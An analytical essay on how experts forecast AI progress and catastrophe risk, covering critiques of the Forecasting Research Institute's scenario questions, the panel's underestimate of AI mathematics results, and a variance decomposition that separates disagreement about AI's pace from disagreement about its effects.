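The institute scores answers by their squared error, so this forecaster should answer 36% despite believing that rapid progress has only a 23% chance. Another forecaster could give the same answer because they expect panelists to choose almost at random. The description of the scenarios was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question.

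The institute corrected the wording of its report after titotal raised the problem. It defended the question, saying it wanted one it could score because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Karger added that the format separates a stubborn person's own opinion from their forecast of what their peers will say. He also said the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the report as a whole didn't depend on this question, but would have asked for the probability directly and added separate questions that the institute could score.

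I think titotal is right about the question, but the mistake doesn't undermine the catastrophe forecasts for each scenario. Each forecast assumes its scenario has happened, so it doesn't depend on how likely the scenario was. The mistake does leave us without real probabilities for the scenarios, so we can't calculate how much of the experts' overall 5% comes from the possibility of rapid progress.

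Yarrow Bouchard, whom titotal credits with noticing the error, also argued in a comment under titotal's post that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining all the abilities in that scenario by the end of 2030 at well below one in a thousand. Forecasters on Metaculus, for example, didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Bouchard suspected that calling such a demanding scenario "slow" would lead panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

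This objection is only partly right, because the institute asked which scenario would match best, so a world with even less progress would still count as slow. The institute also accepted Bouchard's point that it should have included the words "best matching" when it reported the results. But the lack of a scenario in which AI stalls does affect the comparison of risks. A forecaster who thinks stalled AI would be almost harmless had no way to say so, and including such a scenario might have widened the gap in estimated risk between the lowest and highest scenarios.

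Developments in 2026 have also made parts of the slow scenario look less demanding. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take human experts about three hours, according to tests by the research group METR cited by the Forecasting Research Institute. The slow scenario involves longer jobs but only about a 50% success rate, so AI has probably already reached that part of it. Bouchard's objection is stronger for household robots.

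### The forecast about Millennium Prize problems

The panel's forecasts about mathematics give some idea of how well its members anticipate progress. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous unsolved problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the panel's second survey, in which 277 experts estimated how likely AI was to solve another, or give substantial help in solving one. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%.

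Less than a year later, on 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of the company's internal systems, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof shows that the equations describing how fluids move can break down in finite time, or "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it.

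The median expert gave a solution a 60% chance by 2040, so its early arrival doesn't make that forecast wrong. But the quarter of experts who gave less than 30% were far off, and hardly anyone expected a solution so soon. Todd, a member of the panel, reviews forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and admits to having given a solution only a 7% chance by December 2027. Panelists also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, but Todd reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026.

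Judging whether a Millennium Prize problem has been solved does not require a theory of intelligence. The experts still gave very different probabilities, and Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between forecasters. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve, and the outcome of the Millennium Prize question is now known.

If the panel underestimated progress in general, its members may now think the rapid scenario more likely than they did in the spring. That should make them more worried, but perhaps not much more. An expert with the median views who became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate for this century from 5% to 10%. Success in mathematics doesn't justify that certainty, because the rapid scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical tasks. Todd notes that forecasters were right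 to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

The results in mathematics also make the slow scenario harder to use. The scenario describes AI that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Someone told to assume slow progress now has to ignore part of the description or imagine that AI will be worse at mathematics in 2030 than it is today. Two forecasters who read the same description might therefore picture different systems. One might imagine AI that excels at mathematics but can't do simple physical tasks, while the other imagines a mediocre assistant.

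## Measuring how much disagreement remains once AI progress is fixed

The panel's published medians don't show how much experts still disagree about catastrophe when they all assume the same AI progress, but similar information exists for the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three scenarios and calculates how much of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement over the pace of AI progress. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring whether people disagree because they expect different AI systems. But the forecasts cover growth, jobs and wealth in the United States, not catastrophe.

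The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. Most of the 4,866 experts invited didn't take part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers.

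The study tested a claim by the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, forecasters would mostly agree about what a given AI would do to the economy, but differ because some expect far more capable AI than others.

Economists' raw forecasts suggest that much disagreement remains once AI progress is fixed. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.0% in the years to 2030 under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Under rapid progress, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, which is wider than the gap between the slow and rapid medians.

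### How the calculation works

Participants gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth twice, once without assuming a scenario and once assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each set of answers. They then combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario and calculated each participant's implied growth forecast for it from their other answers and the probability they gave to rapid progress.

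Now imagine picking an economist at random, using that economist's probabilities to decide whether progress is rapid, and drawing a growth rate from their forecast for that scenario. Let $Y$ be the growth rate, $I$ the economist, and $R$ the scenario, which is 1 for rapid progress and 0 otherwise. The law of total variance says that the variance of any quantity is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. Grouping the forecasts by scenario gives

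$$V[Y] = E\big[V[Y \mid R]\big] + V\big[E[Y \mid R]\big]$$

Within each scenario, we can apply the same law again and group the forecasts by economist:

$$V[Y] = E\big[V[Y \mid R, I]\big] + E\big[V(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)\big] + V\big[E[Y \mid R]\big]$$

The terms, from left to right, are:

- *own uncertainty*, which is how unsure each economist is about growth even after being told the scenario;
- *disagreement about effects*, which is how much the economists' average forecasts differ from each other within the same scenario;
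- *variation between scenarios*, which is how much expected growth changes from one scenario to the other.

It would be natural to assume that variation between scenarios measures disagreement about the pace of AI. Most of it doesn't. Let $p_i$ be the probability that economist $i$ gives to rapid progress, $\bar{p}$ the average of these probabilities, and $d$ the difference between the group's expected growth under rapid progress and otherwise. Then

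$$V\big[E[Y \mid R]\big] = \bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\,d^2 = \overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\;d^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_i)\,d^2$$

The term with $p_i(1-p_i)$ is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. If every economist gave rapid progress a 14% chance, they would agree about pace, but this term would still be positive because each would be uncertain. Only $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)\,d^2$ measures disagreement about pace.

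The paper's appendix applies the method to two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Disagreement about pace accounts for 11% of the variance in this example, and disagreement about effects accounts for 3%. So the calculation can detect disagreement about pace when there is a lot of it.

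### What the economists disagreed about

For growth in 2030, 78.7% of the variance came from the economists' own uncertainty within a scenario, 16.1% from disagreement about effects, and 5.2% from variation between scenarios. Of that 5.2%, 4.9 percentage points came from uncertainty about pace and only 0.3 from disagreement about it.

A thread announcing the results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), described the whole 5.2% as "attributable to disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". This makes disagreement about the pace of AI progress look about 17 times as important as it was. Leaving out each person's own uncertainty, 98% of the disagreement was about its effects.

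The figures imply that the economists' probabilities of rapid progress had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and that expected growth was only about one point higher under rapid progress than otherwise. The share for pace is so small because even large differences of opinion about pace can't change a growth forecast much when growth hardly depends on it. If every economist had been certain, with 14% of them sure that progress would be rapid and the rest sure it wouldn't, the whole 5.2% would have been disagreement about pace, but that is still only a third of the disagreement about effects.

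The paper also reports results for other groups, for 2050 and for other outcomes, including labour force participation, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one:

| Share of variance | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about pace | Disagreement about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth 2030, economists | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth 2030, AI experts | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
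| Growth 2030, superforecasters | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Growth 2030, public | 75.5% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Growth 2050, economists | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Growth 2050, AI experts | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Participation 2050, economists | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Participation 2050, AI experts | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Disagreement about pace accounts for no more than 0.8% of the variance for any group, outcome or year, and disagreement about effects is always at least roughly 20 times as large. People's own uncertainty usually outweighs their disagreements, but not in the AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, where most of the variance is disagreement about effects.

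A second survey gives some support to these results without relying on fitted distributions. In February 2026, the institute's standing panel answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study, but the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both. The two surveys had different participants, which could also have affected the comparison.

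### Where disagreement about pace could be hiding

The calculation probably counts some disagreement about the pace of AI progress as disagreement about its effects. Economists differed widely on how likely slow progress is, with a quarter giving it 17% or less and another quarter 60% or more. Because the calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress can forecast different growth for that scenario.

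For growth in 2030, the error is likely to be small. The slow and moderate medians are 0.6 points apart. If the economists' relative weights on slow and moderate progress had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, this would add a standard deviation of about 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 points to their forecasts, accounting for a little over 1% of the total variance. Counting that share as disagreement about AI progress would still leave about nine-tenths of the disagreement in effects.

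The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may expect very different AI 20 years later. Among economists, disagreement about effects on labour force participation rises from 11.6% of the variance for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050. Some of that increase could be disagreement about how fast AI will progress after 2030 rather than about its effects.

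The researchers also had to leave out people whose answers were inconsistent, such as someone who thought rapid progress was likely and would transform growth but gave a narrow overall forecast. They removed between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, and around 40% of the public's growth forecasts. The people removed may have been those whose forecasts depended most on the pace of AI progress. They capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme forecasts wouldn't dominate the variance, although some experts expected much higher growth under rapid progress.

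Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include people with the most extreme beliefs about rapid progress. Published forecasts differ far more than those of the economists in their sample. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. The first explanation it gives for the gap is disagreement about which jobs AI can automate. Cunningham may therefore be right about the most prominent optimists and pessimists, even if he is wrong about the typical economist.

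### The same arithmetic for a catastrophe

An invented example shows how we could separate pace from effects in two people's risk estimates. Anna thinks there is a 50% chance of rapid AI progress. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Ben gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and puts the risk at 1% if it is rapid and 0.1% if it is slow. Their overall estimates are

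$$\text{Anna: } 0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 11\%$$

$$\text{Ben: } 0.3 \times 1\% + 0.7 \times 0.1\% = 0.37\%$$

Suppose Anna persuades Ben that she is right about pace, but he keeps his own view of how dangerous each scenario would be. His estimate rises to

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 0.1\% = 0.55\%$$

If he instead keeps his view of pace and accepts her view of the danger, it rises to

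$$0.3 \times 20\% + 0.7 \times 2\% = 7.4\%$$

Anna's estimate is about 30 times Ben's. Pace contributes a factor of about 1.5 and danger a factor of 20, and these multiply exactly to give the whole gap only because Anna's risk is 20 times Ben's in both scenarios. In percentage points, the separate effects don't add up to the whole gap, because the effect of pace depends on how dangerous someone thinks rapid progress would be. Adopting Anna's view of pace adds 0.18 points to Ben's estimate if he keeps his own view of the danger, but 3.6 points if he has already accepted hers.

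We can also apply the economists' calculation to Anna and Ben, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. Their own uncertainty within a scenario then makes up 87% of the variance, disagreement about effects 6.4%, uncertainty about pace 6.2% and disagreement about pace 0.3%. These shares roughly resemble those for economic growth, even though Anna and Ben disagree by a factor of 30. A large share for uncertainty therefore doesn't mean that people nearly agree. For a rare event that either happens or doesn't, most of the variance comes from not knowing whether it will happen, so for catastrophe it would be better to analyse the variance of the probabilities people give.

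Even then, as with the AI Impacts surveys, variance would mostly reflect the highest estimates, so researchers would need to look at ratios as well.

### What a shared scenario can show about definitions

The study had no comparison group that read different descriptions, so it can't show how much a definition changes a forecast. But economists who were given the same list of abilities still disagreed in their forecasts for the rapid scenario, which suggests that different ideas of intelligence weren't the main reason they disagreed. The reasons they gave were mostly about economics, such as how slowly businesses adopt new technology and whether new jobs replace old ones. The blogger at Bayesian Investor similarly thought that most of their own disagreement with the median participant about 2030 could come from how fast AI spreads through the economy.

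However, the economists may still have pictured different systems from one another, as may the panel's members. Someone who imagined excellent software but clumsy robots would expect fewer people to leave work than someone who imagined robots that could work in any factory. In the calculation, this would appear as disagreement about effects.

Karger and colleagues think the problem is limited, because participants who departed from the scenario descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This is reassuring, but participants may not have written down everything they assumed. The 16.1% is best read as an upper estimate of how much the economists disagreed about the economics itself, because an unknown part of it comes from different readings of the scenarios.

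### Would the result hold for catastrophe?

There are good reasons to expect disagreement about catastrophe to be mostly about AI's effects too. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from capable AI, a forecaster has to judge what goals AI systems will have, whether people can control them and how governments will react. Economists forecasting growth have a long historical record, which the survey displayed prominently, but there is no record of AI catastrophes, so judgments about them have more room to differ. Across the panel's questions, which cover many subjects, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation to disagreement, compared with about a sixth for the economists' 2030 growth forecasts. The 2023 collaboration also supports this expectation, since the two sides agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100 but still disagreed about the risk.

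The pace of AI progress seems to matter more for catastrophe risk than for economic growth. The median economist's growth forecast for 2030 is about 1.7 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the panel's median risk of an AI-caused catastrophe this century is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Disagreement about pace contributes $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)\,d^2$, where $d$ is the difference between the scenarios, so it could matter much more when that difference is larger.

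Suppose everyone accepted the panel's median risk estimates of 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, treated moderate progress like slow progress, and disagreed about pace as much as the economists did. The economists' probabilities of rapid progress had a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the two medians are 8 percentage points apart, so the resulting risk estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 percentage points. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the standard deviations for the questions about extinction and disempowerment were more than 20 points. Those questions and respondents were different, but disagreement about pace until 2030 would have to be far greater than the economists' to explain a spread that large.

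The economists' scenarios fix AI progress only until 2030, and much of the disagreement may be about what comes later. In 2023, the sceptics' and the concerned participants' median dates for AI displacing humans were 405 years apart. If researchers applied the economists' method to these two groups using scenarios for 2030, they would count that disagreement about timelines as disagreement about effects.

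### Attempts to break down AI risk itself

No study seems to have published a similar breakdown of a representative group's AI risk estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into steps and gives each a probability, but it reports finding no expert estimates of these probabilities and uses illustrative values instead. The structure of the panel's survey of catastrophic risk would allow a variance decomposition, but its published summary doesn't include one.

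Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models extracted the premises behind each conclusion, including unstated ones, and compared optimists' arguments about AI risk with pessimists'. When two arguments made incompatible claims, the models classified the clash and checked whether resolving another clash would also resolve it. A clash that wouldn't be resolved this way is a root of the disagreement.

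For existential risk, an average of 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about current facts and 11.1% were about values. That leaves only about 4% for definitions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Their root disagreements included whether AI would advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

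The 4% is a share of clashes between arguments, so it doesn't show how much anyone's risk estimate depends on a definition. A single clash over the meaning of "control" could affect an estimate more than ten clashes over causes. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be their real ones.

The method could also miss some verbal disputes. The models looked for incompatible claims about the same proposition. If one guest says superintelligence is impossible and another says it is coming soon, but they mean different things by the word, the models might record a clash of forecasts even though the guests don't disagree. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer them. Still, the method picks up some definitional disputes. In the debate about whether AI can provide real companionship, Koçak and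 colleagues found that definitions caused more clashes than their share of the premises would predict, although that part of the sample was small and the difference wasn't statistically significant.
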